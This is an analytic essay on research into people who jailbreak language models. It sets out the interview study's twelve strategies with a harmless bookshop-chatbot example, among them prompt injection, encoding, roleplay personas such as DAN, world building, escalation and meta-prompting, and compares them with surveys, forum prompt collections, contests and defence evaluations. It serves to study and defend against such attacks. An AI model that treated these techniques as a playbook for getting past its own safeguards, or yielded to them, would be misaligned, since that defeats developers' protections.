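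Most participants had no system for recording what they tried or what the model answered. Participant 1 kept his notes partly in his head and partly in documents that had become "a jumbled mess". Participant 13 used Apple notes and threads on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and wished he were more disciplined. Many others also thought they should have a better system. Participant 6 was an exception. He used a spreadsheet to compare models' scores and hoped to extend it to about a hundred models.

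The same prompt can get a different answer the second time, so a screenshot of one success doesn't show whether the person succeeded on the first try or the fortieth. Without a record of the failures, other people can't tell a reliable attack from a lucky one, or know whether an attack has stopped working because the developer changed something. Keeping so few records also fits poorly with the definition of red teaming as a "semi-structured" activity, since for most participants the structure was in the conversation with the model and very little of it was preserved.

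### Is "non-malicious" a finding?

The interviews contain some evidence about intent. Participants spoke at length about what they wanted from the models, and mostly described play, curiosity or a wish to warn people. It seems unlikely that many of the 28 were hiding a criminal motive, especially as most let the researchers print their names, though someone could have done so for the length of an interview.

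Generalizing from these 28 people to all red teamers is much harder, because the researchers recruited people who share jailbreaks openly and count only open sharing as red teaming. Inie and colleagues reply that red teaming is the work of "ethical hackers" who imitate real attacks. They consider it "inherently non-malicious", unlike jailbreaking, which can be malicious.

This definition matches how the military and the security industry use the term, but it excludes malicious people from the start, so the interviews can't show how many of the people who attack language models are malicious.

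The reply also treats openness as a sign of good intentions, but the two don't always go together. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot that its operators market directly to cybercriminals. Anyone can find it on Google, and its prices are public. Conversely, someone who jailbreaks a chatbot alone at home out of curiosity may be completely harmless, but doesn't count as a red teamer because they haven't shared anything.

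People can mean no harm without being on the developer's side. The researchers compare their participants to a military red team, which works for the same side as the blue team. The comparison fits the professionals, but it fits participant 10 only loosely, since he wanted to show that OpenAI wasn't in control, and it doesn't fit participant 20, who was just having fun. Publishing a working jailbreak also makes it available to people with worse intentions, which may be what worried participant 10's critic. NVIDIA recommends telling the model's owner first, so that the owner has a chance to fix the weakness. Inie and colleagues used "responsible disclosure" as one of their tags, but they don't report how many participants disclosed jailbreaks this way.

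Institutions connected to the researchers have described the finding in different ways. The NVIDIA post changes "non-malicious" to "never malicious" and adds that red teamers want "quite the opposite" of harm, which is too strong a claim to base on 28 people's descriptions of themselves. The news page of the ITU, where Inie and Derczynski worked, introduces the study by asking about the intentions of people who use language models for "malicious purposes", but the researchers left those people out.

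The wider community is more mixed. According to LiFO, some members of the large jailbreaking groups care about safety and some are curious, while others are annoyed by the companies' filters or have much darker reasons. This is a journalist's impression and doesn't show how common each motive is. Annoyance at filters is an ordinary and quite harmless motive, but it isn't among the motivations listed in the study. The subject did come up in the interviews, since the researchers used the tags "censorship" and "unwanted safety", but they left both in the uncategorised group.

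## The twelve strategies the interviewees described

When Inie and colleagues asked people to imagine a toolbox for attacking a language model, a few objected to the question, since you normally know what a tool does before you pick it up. Participant 19 said that what he had was "more like pile of powders and potions", and that he had no idea what was in them. Inie and colleagues still sorted everyone's answers into five categories, twelve strategies and 35 techniques. The AI security site 0din takes the three levels of its *Jailbreak Taxonomy* from the study.

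### From tagged passages to a taxonomy

A strategy here is a general approach to getting restricted output, and a technique is one concrete way of carrying it out. For example, asking for a poem is one technique for the strategy of changing a request's genre.

During open coding, the researchers tagged 190 passages "strategy" and 134 "tool". They reread these passages, noted what was distinctive about each approach, and compared their notes with the hunches they had written down while the interviews were still going on. From this they drew up a list of names, sorted it into strategies and techniques, and then checked their descriptions against the passages. The technique names are mostly the participants' own words, but the researchers invented the names of the strategies and categories.

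Inie and colleagues also supplied the tidy division into strategies. Apart from the professionals, most participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, or up to a day if they planned to write about it, and they made most decisions while typing. Participant 14 relied on "snap judgments about what techniques will work". The researchers compare the task to a "wicked problem", a term from planning theory for a problem with no clear stopping point and no complete list of possible solutions. They acknowledge that few hobbyists had a strategy in the military sense, which includes knowing why and when to do something.

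| Category | What the tester changes | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The form of the text | Code and encoding, prompt injection, stylizing |
| Rhetoric | The argument | Persuasion and manipulation, Socratic questioning |
| Possible worlds | The rules of the setting | Emulations, world building |
| Fictionalizing | The genre, the plot or the speaker | Switching genres, re-storying, roleplaying |
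| Stratagems | The way of using the model | Scattershot, meta-prompting |

To illustrate most of these strategies, suppose the developer of an online bookshop's chatbot has told it never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A tester wants to find out who the murderer is.

### Language strategies

In **code and encoding**, the tester writes the request, or asks for the answer, in a format other than ordinary sentences, such as a programming language, a simple cipher or a database table. The bookshop tester might ask for a table of the novel's characters and what each was doing on the night of the murder. She expects this to matter because safety training may not carry over to an unusual format. Participant 14 used a format in which GPT-3 was supposed to get its answers from a Python tool. He said this overcame many of the model's limitations, and he picked that tool because it was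 well documented.

This strategy can take more technical knowledge than any other. Some participants sent the model grids of numbers that imitated its internal structure. Others exploited the way a model splits text into chunks, or "tokens", because some rare tokens make it behave strangely. Participant 17 expected people to eventually give up English for precise instructions that would confuse models in ways nobody could foresee.

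**Prompt injection** works because the model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text together. The tester adds text that looks like a new instruction, or like a sign that the user's message has ended. At the bookshop, she might make part of her message look like a notice from the shop's management about a new policy on endings. The tester needs some idea of how applications put their prompts together, and the exact wording matters a lot.

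Inie and colleagues had trouble deciding where prompt injection belonged. The preprint puts it under language because testers have to fit the wording to the particular model and prompt. The journal version puts it there because the attack joins untrusted text to the developer's trusted text. Neither reason has much to do with how they describe the language category, which they compare to a person switching from English to Swahili. They also include the "strong arm attack", in which participant 20 typed a command in capitals as if he were an administrator. Many people would call this a jailbreak instead, because he was describing a way past a content filter.

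In **stylizing**, the tester keeps the request and changes its tone or wording. This is the only strategy that the researchers attribute to all 28 participants, and anyone who can write can use it. Participant 14 wrote like a professor giving instructions to a student, with correct capitals and no spelling mistakes. Participant 22 used servile words such as "gladly". Participant 11 reissued the same request with every synonym he could think of, and participant 10 gave the model a few examples to continue. A language model continues the text it receives, so the style of a request can affect which answers are likely.

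### Rhetorical strategies

**Persuasion and manipulation** covers techniques that might also work on a person. In one of them, escalating, the tester gets the model to agree to something small, then asks for slightly more each time. Participant 24 used it to try to get a model to describe turning the world into paper clips. He first asked how to get more paper clips, and the model suggested building a factory. He then asked about a thousand tons and a million tons, and usually had to push hard before it proposed converting all the matter on Earth. Our bookshop tester might start with the victim's habits, move on to which suspects lied, and only then ask about the last chapter.

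Participant 24 also told a model that he was trying to do the right thing. "Maybe it's reverse psychology," he said, and the researchers named the technique after this remark. It's a poor name, because reverse psychology usually means asking for the opposite of what you want, and he was presenting himself as well-intentioned.

Another technique, distraction, puts the request inside an unrelated task such as a translation. Participant 10 thought that the request got through because the change of context made the model associate the situation with "this other set of priorities". In the preprint, he adds that he doesn't know if this is right, but the journal version unfortunately omits that sentence. Testers' explanations are valuable because they show what people will try next, but they are guesses about a system that none of the testers could see inside.

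These techniques require mostly social knowledge. Participant 14 imagined writing for a diligent person with a high school education who wasn't allowed to ask questions. Inie told Dolan that security for language models is now closer to social engineering (tricking people into giving you access) than to scanning networks and cracking passwords.

**Socratic questioning** has a narrower purpose, to expose bias. The tester avoids slurs and refers to a group indirectly, through a nationality, a religious symbol, a famous place or a physical feature. Or she asks for stories about types of people, such as a surgeon and a nurse, and checks whether the model always makes the surgeon a man. The question contains nothing offensive, so a filter is unlikely to block it, and any stereotype in the answer probably comes from the training data. The tester needs to know which stereotypes exist and which hints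 point to which group, but she doesn't need to know any programming.

### Participant 9's grid

Participant 9 described a systematic way of looking for bias. He would list 10 or 20 approaches and then "buckets" of sensitive attributes, of which he named seven: race, ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, age, ability and body type. Putting the approaches on one side of a spreadsheet and the attributes on the other makes a grid of 70 to 140 cells, and the tester tries to cover every one.

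A smaller version shows why this is useful. Suppose a company wants to use a model to write about people at work, and a tester picks three approaches and three attributes. For the cell that combines reference letters with age, she asks for a letter about a 28-year-old accountant, then one about a 61-year-old accountant with an identical record. If the first letter praises the accountant's ideas and the second praises only her loyalty, the tester counts a failure. One difference could be chance, so she makes ten such comparisons for each cell. The results below are invented.

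| Failures out of 10 | Age | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Short story | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Reference letter | 5 | 1 | 0 |

As the columns show, the model failed most often on age, 11 times out of 30, compared with 4 times on gender and once on nationality. The rows list failures by approach. Direct questions produced only one failure in 30 comparisons, so a tester who only asked the model what it thought of older workers would have concluded that it had no problem with them.

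The comparison is only fair if she tests every attribute with the same approaches. If she had used stories for age and direct questions for gender, the model would have looked much worse on age, partly because stories work better. The percentages also apply only to her prompts. Participant 16 complained about people who regenerate the answer to one prompt 100 times, get 12 toxic outputs and say that the model is "12% toxic".

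The grid can't reveal a bias against a group that isn't on the list. It also gets big quickly. At ten comparisons per cell, someone would have to read 700 to 1,400 pairs of answers to complete participant 9's full version.

### Possible worlds and fiction

In an **emulation**, the tester asks the model to behave like another system, such as a computer running Linux. One participant called this "unreal computing". If he tried to visit a website and it couldn't be found, he would tell the model to imagine that it worked. He could remove a bug by saying it no longer existed. Participants expected this to help because the imaginary machine has whatever rules the tester gives it. The bookshop tester might ask for an imaginary library catalogue and look up the novel's plot summary. She would need to know roughly how the real system behaves, so some familiarity with computers helps.

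In **world building**, the tester describes a world like ours but without certain restrictions. This takes imagination but no programming. Participant 13 used an "opposite world" and asked what the model's "goody two-shoes" character might do there. Many others made up scenarios in which the unwanted action would be right or even urgent. Participant 28 thought that a lot of attacks amounted to putting a request in an innocuous context. At the bookshop, a tester could describe a country where everyone reads the last page first and considers it rude to hide an ending.

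**Switching genres** is the simplest of the fictionalizing strategies. The tester asks for the same content as a poem, a game or a forum post. Participant 13 got instructions for raising the dead by asking for them in a poem. Participant 24 would ask for a forum post without saying it should be negative, then ask for increasingly unpleasant versions. Testers often assume the model has seen plenty of similar text in training. A model that has learned from many detective stories and limericks should easily produce a limerick about a butler, and the tester hopes it will give the rules of the genre more weight than the rule about endings.

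**Re-storying** changes the direction of a narrative already under way. In an example from Participant 17, a character based on the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky checked prompts for danger, and attackers continued the story by having him die of a heart attack. Participant 17 explained that, for a language model, the security check was just another narrative to continue, "as if it was writing a book". The researchers note that re-storying takes no coding skill. Redirecting a model by prompt injection usually takes some technical knowledge.

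In **roleplaying**, the tester takes on a role or gives one to the model. The bookshop tester might say that she is the novel's editor and needs to check the summary. People also shared templates for personas that supposedly had no restrictions, the best known being DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". In a much milder version, Participant 11 asked what arguments someone who believed a claim would make, instead of asking for arguments for the claim. Participant 14 speculated that the speaker's role matters because bad questions on the internet tend to get bad answers, so a model trained on that text may answer a professor better than someone who can't spell. To play a role like the professor, the tester has to know how such a person would talk.

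### Stratagems

The researchers use "stratagems" for tactics that depend on how the tester operates the model. **Scattershot** means making many attempts with little or no change to the request. The tester regenerates the answer, starts a new conversation, or raises the "temperature", a setting that makes the output more random. This can work because the model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Starting a new conversation also removes the earlier text, which would otherwise affect later answers. Participant 10 gave the example of a story in which werewolves start to appear. "There's no hope," he said, except to undo everything until there are no more werewolves.

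**Meta-prompting** means asking the model to help with the attack. Participant 19 would ask what the model would say if it didn't have a certain restriction. Participant 7 would point out the difference between what he wanted and what he got, then ask how he should have worded the request. The tester hopes the model can write a better prompt than she can. If the bookshop's chatbot won't name the murderer, it might still suggest questions a curious reader could ask about the final chapter.

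According to Inie and colleagues, stratagems often require some awareness of how models work. Changing the temperature does, but anyone can regenerate an answer they didn't like.

### Problems with the scheme

The study's abstract lists 35 techniques, and its table has 35 entries, but only 34 are different. Stop sequences, which are markers that make a model treat a piece of text as finished, appear twice, under both code and prompt injection. The preprint's table had 36 entries, including the same duplicate, so the number 35 may date from then. The later table omits the "surprise attack", the opposite of escalating, in which a tester uses prepared strings that make an application comply immediately.

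Possible worlds and fictionalizing are hard to tell apart, and Inie and colleagues admit that the two are similar. They say that possible worlds have entirely new ethics or physics, while fictionalizing uses existing genres and people. However, one of their examples of a possible world is a fight between Roman gladiators, who existed and are the subject of a film genre. A blog post from NVIDIA, which employs one of the co-authors, defines possible worlds as shifting the context of the interaction, and fictionalizing as shifting to a "fictional world or set of conditions". The second definition is close to the study's own definition of possible worlds, so the post nearly swaps the two categories, which suggests that other people will have trouble telling them apart too.

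Some examples could fit several strategies. In one well-known prompt, the model plays a dead grandmother telling bedtime stories. The researchers classify it as distraction, although it is plainly roleplaying as well. Participant 14's remarks about writing like a professor appear under both formal language and claiming authority. NVIDIA points out that an attack can also combine techniques. It's therefore better to give a prompt several labels than to assign it to a single category.

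A few of the examples aren't attacks. Participant 14 wrote like a professor to get more accurate answers, and participant 10 gave examples because this would "just fix it" nine times out of ten. The researchers had set ordinary uses aside, but they seem to have included some ordinary prompting advice anyway. Inie and colleagues note that the line between intended and adversarial use is often unclear, so using one of the 34 techniques isn't enough to identify someone as an attacker.

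The categories are also defined in different ways. Most describe what the tester does to the text or conversation, but Socratic questioning is defined mainly by its goal of finding bias. A tester could look for bias through stories, roleplay or code, and participant 9's grid combines identity attributes with other approaches in this way.

Inie and colleagues say that their taxonomy is exhaustive only for what they documented in their interviews, and they offer it as a starting point. Each technique is included because an interviewee described it. The taxonomy has no information on how well the techniques work, so a tester can't use it to decide what to try first.

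### Taxonomies built from collected prompts

Most other researchers have studied the prompts instead of the people who write them. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), Liu and colleagues sorted 78 prompts from a public jailbreak site into three types and ten patterns. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains the three types. Pretending puts the model in a hypothetical role-playing game. Attention shifting pits the model's training to continue text against its training to refuse. Privilege escalation presents the model as being in a special mode where the rules don't apply.

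Pretending was by far the most common type. By Liu and colleagues' percentages, only 5 of the 78 prompts used attention shifting and 14 used privilege escalation, and many of those also included pretending. They attribute this to pretending needing only a change of context, while the other types need more complicated logic. Using the "sudo mode" pattern, for instance, requires knowing what "sudo" means on a computer. This fits the interviews, in which the strategies based on stories and worlds also needed the least technical knowledge.

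*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven families of attack, which come from earlier taxonomies and from attacks collected in a red teaming challenge. Going by names and definitions, the three schemes line up roughly like this:

| Interview category | Closest type in Liu and colleagues | Closest family in *Guarding the Guardrails* |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Privilege escalation, in part | Encoding and obfuscation; privilege escalation |
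| Rhetoric | Attention shifting, in part | Persuasion; cognitive overload and attention misalignment |
| Possible worlds | Pretending | Impersonation and fictional scenarios |
| Fictionalizing | Pretending | Impersonation and fictional scenarios |
| Stratagems | None | None |

Both of the other schemes combine possible worlds with fictionalizing, which is another reason to doubt that the two need separate categories. Neither scheme has an equivalent of stratagems, because a saved prompt doesn't show that its writer pressed the button forty times, started a new conversation after a refusal, or asked the model for advice. Researchers can learn this only by watching or asking people, which is the best argument for the interviews. *Guarding the Guardrails* also has two families, goal-conflicting attacks and data poisoning attacks, that don't match any single interview category.

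Other taxonomies use different principles. Inie and colleagues mention one that sorts prompts by linguistic level, from spelling up to what the speaker means in context, and another based on persuasion techniques from the social sciences. *JailMeter* (2026) separates prompts that people write by hand from those that another language model generates or an algorithm optimises. Nearly all of the interviewees' twelve strategies would be in the handwritten group. This division is reasonable for comparing attack software, but it isn't much use for understanding what the interviewees were thinking.

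Collected prompts also reflect the occasion they were written for. In HackAPrompt, Schulhoff's competition, the goal was almost always to make a model output one fixed phrase. Inie and colleagues reasonably ask whether this affected the strategies that competitors chose. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a related effect. They reviewed 228 red teaming exercises and methods, and found that instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. They then ran 22,500 automated attacks, varying only the instructions and the target models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they gave explicit definitions of it. The attackers were programs, so people might react differently. The interview study could also have been affected by framing, because its interviewers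 suggested targets for the live demonstrations.

Inie and colleagues count the overlap between their scheme and others, which covers roleplay, persuasion and encoding, as confirmation of their findings. The overlap is weaker support for the number of categories or the boundaries between them, because the schemes differ on both.

### Why techniques expire before strategies

The researchers observed that techniques often become outdated sooner than strategies. A technique is specific enough for a developer to detect. If many people post the same persona template, the developer can collect the posts and train the model to refuse the template, or add a filter that recognises the wording. NVIDIA makes a similar point about public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. Developers can patch a model against those prompts, so a perfect score doesn't show that the model is secure.

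A strategy is harder to remove because it usually relies on something ordinary users want. Hardly anyone would complain if the bookshop stopped its chatbot from answering in cipher, but a chatbot that couldn't discuss stories, play characters or answer a series of related questions would be useless for selling novels. Participants had noticed this problem. Participant 24 worried that closing down attacks would lead to "anodyne waffly answers", and participant 25 said some models had an "incurable LinkedIn brain condition".

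A strategy can keep working after one of its techniques stops. Participant 28, interviewed in 2022, had heard that the classic form of prompt injection didn't work at all against Anthropic's model, and he wondered whether prompt injection had lasted only from early to late 2022. Nearly three years later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported new attacks that got past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. It also reports that human attackers use reframing, role-playing and obfuscation, which would all have been familiar to the interviewees.

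Prompts that people shared online also provide some evidence. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used voting records from a prompt-sharing site to estimate which jailbreaks people were using each day, and found that one prompt after another dominated for a while. The estimate assumes that some users pick prompts with many votes and others pick those that are rising fast. It therefore measures popularity, and a prompt can become less popular while it still works.

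Feffer and colleagues provide more direct evidence of failure. Their prompts failed when sent to the target models as first written, so they had to use a program that revises each prompt in response to the model's answers. They also report that an automated persuasion method from 2024, which had outperformed algorithmic attacks when it first appeared, was ineffective on their targets. Persuasion may well still work as a strategy, even though this way of automating it failed against those models.

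Taxonomies can go out of date too, especially when their categories closely follow the wording of existing prompts. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) extended Liu and colleagues' scheme because newer prompts needed additional categories. One category in the extended scheme covers prompts that give the model a strong moral argument for breaking its guidelines. Participant 24 tried a simple form of this in 2022, when he told a model that he was trying to do the right thing.

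CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response* describes a more recent case, in which Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after the model launched in 2026, and US export controls then led to a temporary worldwide shutdown. Anthropic brought the model back with an updated filter and claimed that it blocked the exploit more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one exploit, so it doesn't show how well the filter would block a new attack based on the same strategy.

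### Whether skilled people still succeed

None of the participants in the original study doubted that red teamers would keep succeeding. When the interviewer asked participant 23 whether any model could be provoked into misbehaving, he said yes, and couldn't think of a time when his team had failed. He was talking about the models of 2022, which were much easier to break.

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports him, but jailbreaking now takes much more effort on some subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the institute's testers broke the safeguards of every system they tried. Over six months, however, the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. With one model, they needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes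 the difference to companies' investment in protecting a few dangerous areas. A model can therefore be very secure in those areas while people still get it to produce insults and post them on Twitter.

The strongest defence against human testers was probably Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that screens for forbidden content. The UK AI Security Institute says that people found only one fully successful attack in more than 3,700 hours of human red teaming. By comparison, most of the hobbyists in 2022 gave up or succeeded within an afternoon.

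According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, skilled people still consistently outperform automated attack methods in tests of leading models, especially when a defence changes or a system is complicated. Its researchers held their own competition, with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

How much skill matters depends on the defence. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in September 2025 with 217 active players. About 98% of them solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the final task, which had several layers of defence. Players also did somewhat better at manipulating a model's output (82.5%) than at extracting protected data (74.6%). Participant 28 had predicted in the interviews that attacks on a model's judgement of what is appropriate would work for longer than those that simply tell it to ignore its instructions.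 The contest fits his prediction loosely at best, because its two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty for other reasons.

In July 2026, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack it ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for them, meaning one that works across many harmful requests, for less than an estimated $14,000. The leaderboard measures cost and doesn't study human testers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that someone has found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that gets help with cyberattacks. Both results can be true if the people who found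 it spent more than FAR.AI's estimate or tried something FAR.AI hadn't.

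## Do other people show the same motives and strategies?

Most of the 28 interviewees said they attacked models for fun, and between them they described twelve strategies. They were mostly men in technical jobs who posted their attempts online soon after ChatGPT came out. Since then, other researchers have set novices a jailbreaking task, surveyed ordinary chatbot users, collected prompts from forums and run a worldwide contest. These studies give stronger evidence that other people use the same strategies than that they share the same motives.

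### Novices improvised and experts copied

For *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu and colleagues recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth. All had used ChatGPT before. Fifty were men and 42 were women, and 59 were aged 18 to 25. Each person rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers called those who answered 1 to 5 "novices" and the rest "experts", and picked 46 of each. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, and the other half had to work without AI help.

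"Expert" is too strong a word here, because participants rated themselves, nobody checked the ratings, and few chose 8 or more. Someone who had read a few Reddit threads could reasonably have chosen a 6.

Every participant had to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. The researchers based the task on a 2023 arrest in China, the first they knew of for using ChatGPT to create fake news. They explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples, so that participants wouldn't copy them. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted. They failed at least 766 times in total, an average of more than eight times each.

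Annotators scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed response. Experts were more likely to reach a 2 or 3 and tended to succeed more often. Some novices got only refusals. People who could use ChatGPT as an assistant didn't do significantly better than those who couldn't. The researchers conclude that a successful jailbreak doesn't depend heavily on AI help. This is plausible, but an experiment with 46 people in each group could easily miss a modest benefit.

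The researchers then sorted the recorded attempts into three themes and eight approaches.

| Theme | Approaches | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Direct query | Plain request; minimal modification | 39 novices and 11 experts simply asked for the story, and 21 novices made small changes to the request. None of these attempts worked. |
| Resembling existing prompts | Disguised intent; role play; simulating another AI | 41 experts imitated existing prompts to some degree. Some novices came up with similar ideas themselves. |
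| AI-assisted design | Model as co-designer; model for rewording prompts; model as proxy | Nine people asked ChatGPT to write the whole prompt, and it refused. Others asked for parts of a prompt or a rewording, and one had ChatGPT revise the attack over several rounds. |

Nearly all the experts imitated existing prompts, often down to the stock excuses and the names of the personas. The exact share is unclear. The researchers give the 41 experts who did this as 95.3% of the group, but 41 out of 46 is 89.1%. The percentage would be right for a group of 43.

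This seems to contradict Inie and colleagues' description of people experimenting out of curiosity. Part of the explanation is probably that people rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking. Those who have seen many jailbreaks are likely to consider themselves knowledgeable, and they also have the most prompts to copy. Inie and colleagues' interviewees had far fewer prompts to copy in December 2022.

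The participants also had less reason to be original, because they had a fixed target, a $15 gift card and no audience. A hobbyist who wants to amuse people on Twitter gains little by posting the same persona as everyone else, but that persona is a sensible first choice for someone who just wants the fake news story.

People can also both copy and explore, since many of the interviewees said they borrowed from other people's prompts. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that everyone who knows how to jailbreak a model explores creatively. Creative exploration describes the novices better than the experts. According to the researchers, the novices' prompts were "even more diverse", possibly because they had seen fewer examples.

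Some novices presented the request as a way of keeping somebody safe, and each of them got at least one detailed answer. Many of the interviewees had already invented situations in which the forbidden action was right or urgent, so this pattern is less new than the researchers suggest. The overlap is good evidence for the strategies described in the interview study, because these novices probably hadn't learned the idea from the same group chats.

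Copying prompts also has a practical disadvantage, because popular ones go out of date. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 55 widely shared jailbreaks on successive versions of GPT-3.5. The average attack success rate (the share of attempts that got an answer to a forbidden question) fell from 68.5% on the March 2023 version to 10.3% on the November version.

The eight approaches include none that take several turns, because participants had to make each request in a separate conversation. One suggestion afterwards was to start with a harmless request and move gradually towards the real one. The researchers tried this, and it failed halfway. Participant 24 had used much the same approach in the interviews, with a different target and an earlier model, so one failed trial is weak evidence against the strategy.

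When asked for comments at the end of the experiment, 53 of the 92 participants said that stronger security and regulation were urgent, and 33 were astonished that such a secure-looking model could be manipulated. Many of the interviewees had similar worries, which Inie and colleagues count as a motivation. The participants expressed their worries after seeing the model fail, and some of the interviewees may also have started out of curiosity and become concerned later.

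### Why ordinary users try to get round a refusal

Grosse and Ebert posted their survey in October 2025 but collected the answers in June and July 2024. Of the 3,270 UK adults they screened, 1,166 (35.7%) used a chatbot at least once a week, and 906 of those gave usable answers to the main survey.

The survey's percentages are easy to misread because they use different denominators. Counts for the question about refusals add up to 834 people, of whom 351 remembered a chatbot refusing them at least once. 231 people had tried to make a chatbot answer anyway, 114 once and 117 several times. That is 28% of the 834, or 25% of the full sample of 906.

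About two-thirds of the people who remembered a refusal tried again, so this seems to be a normal reaction. If the people who dropped out were similar to those who stayed, then by mid-2024 roughly one UK adult in ten had jailbroken a chatbot, in the survey's broad sense.

Grosse and Ebert give the reasons as percentages of all 906 respondents, including those who had never tried. The last column below shows percentages of only the 231 who had tried.

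| Reason for trying | People | Share of all 906 | Share of the 231 who tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring capabilities or limits | 129 | 14.2% | 56% |
| Fun or entertainment | 121 | 13.4% | 52% |
| Getting specific information | 120 | 13.2% | 52% |

People could choose more than one reason. Grosse and Ebert report that 191 people gave one reason, 65 gave two and 38 gave all three. These counts can't all be right, because they add up to more than 231. The other counts are consistent if 126 people gave a single reason, in which case nearly half of those who tried had more than one motive.

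Grosse and Ebert say that their results confirm earlier research, including the interviews. They do for fun and exploration, but about half of the survey respondents wanted a particular piece of information, which Inie and colleagues don't list among their participants' motivations. Two respondents wrote in their own reasons. One was writing a book with a chatbot's help and needed a gory scene. The other thought the chatbot had misunderstood the request and wrote, "I was doing nothing wrong". Both seem to have wanted to get past a refusal so they could use the chatbot, not to test it.

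The agreement about fun is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers took that option from previous work and put it on the list. The list didn't include career prospects, attention from other people or concern about safety. Respondents could write these under "other", but people tend to pick from the options they're given. The survey therefore can't show that the interviewees' public-spirited motives are rare.

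People who publish their attempts probably differ from other users. A novelist who needs a gory scene is finished when the chatbot writes it, and has little to post. Someone who jailbreaks for fun may enjoy other people's replies to a post as much as the chatbot's output. If you recruit people from public posts, as Inie and colleagues did, you'll find many who jailbreak for fun and few like the novelist.

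The two groups also put in very different amounts of effort. A survey respondent might have reworded a question once, while many interviewees spent hours on an attack. Chatbots were also more of an everyday tool by 2024. Respondents used them in their free time mainly to look for information, so it isn't surprising that they wanted information when they got round a refusal.

The survey doesn't show how many people have bad intentions either. "Specific information" could mean medical advice or instructions for a crime, and Grosse and Ebert didn't ask which.

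Men in the survey were about twice as likely as women to have tried to get round a refusal: 32% of men (168 people) had done so, compared with 16% of women (60). This suggests that the interviews included few women partly because fewer women jailbreak. But women made up 26% of the jailbreakers in the survey and only 2 or 3 of the 28 interviewees, so the interviews still underrepresent them. The difference in motives between men and women wasn't statistically significant, though women chose entertainment least often (21 people) and men chose information least often (85).

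People who felt more confident with chatbots were more likely to have tried jailbreaking. The newest and the longest-standing users had both tried it more often than those in between. Age made no significant difference. When the researchers put all these characteristics into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant, none predicted jailbreaking. They suggest that overlap between the characteristics may have affected the result, since people who are confident with technology are usually confident with chatbots too.

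The gender gap therefore describes the sample fairly but doesn't explain why men and women differed. Many more men than women used chatbots out of curiosity or for entertainment in their free time, so men may have encountered more refusals. Grosse and Ebert don't report refusals by gender.

### What forum posts leave out

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, using Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They classified 1,405 of the prompts (9.3%) as jailbreaks, relying mostly on the labels people had given their own posts, such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass". Three people then checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly about which were jailbreaks.

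The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into 131 "communities", which, despite the name, are groups of similar texts rather than people. For each pair of prompts, they calculated a similarity score from the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. They linked pairs that scored above 0.5, then used an algorithm to find clusters of linked prompts. This method would put strangers' copies of the same text in one community, but it could separate prompts that expressed the same idea in different words, even if friends had written them.

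About 90% of the communities contained fewer than nine prompts. The largest included personas without restrictions, imaginary computers, stories, and pretend modes with special privileges. Interviewees had described versions of nearly all of these, so the forum data is good evidence that other people used the same strategies.

Prompts shared online are weak evidence of how often people use each strategy, because some prompts are more worth sharing than others. *Don't Listen To Me* also includes a collection of 448 prompts from forums and websites. Only 10 of these rely just on disguising the intent of the request, for example as research or a joke, while 218 ask the model to simulate another AI. Yet disguising intent was a common strategy among the novices in the paper's experiment. The likely reason is that disguises are short and easy to make up, so few people bother to post them. They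 averaged about 40 words, compared with about 360 for the simulations.

The jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection came from 803 accounts, of which 632 (79%) shared a jailbreak only once. But 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine each. The busiest account shared 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days.

The researchers infer that most people who share jailbreaks are amateurs. They may be right, but posting once is poor evidence for this, since a professional might also post once or use a different account on each site. The numbers do fit the interviewees' description of a scene in which a few enthusiasts do much of the work and many other people take part casually.

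The forum data fits less well with Inie and colleagues' emphasis on open sharing. Some people on Discord asked others not to post their prompts on public sites, because they wanted to avoid detection. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The people who shared it worked with others but didn't help developers find the weakness. They may have kept it secret without meaning any harm, since someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for fun also wants the prompt to keep working.

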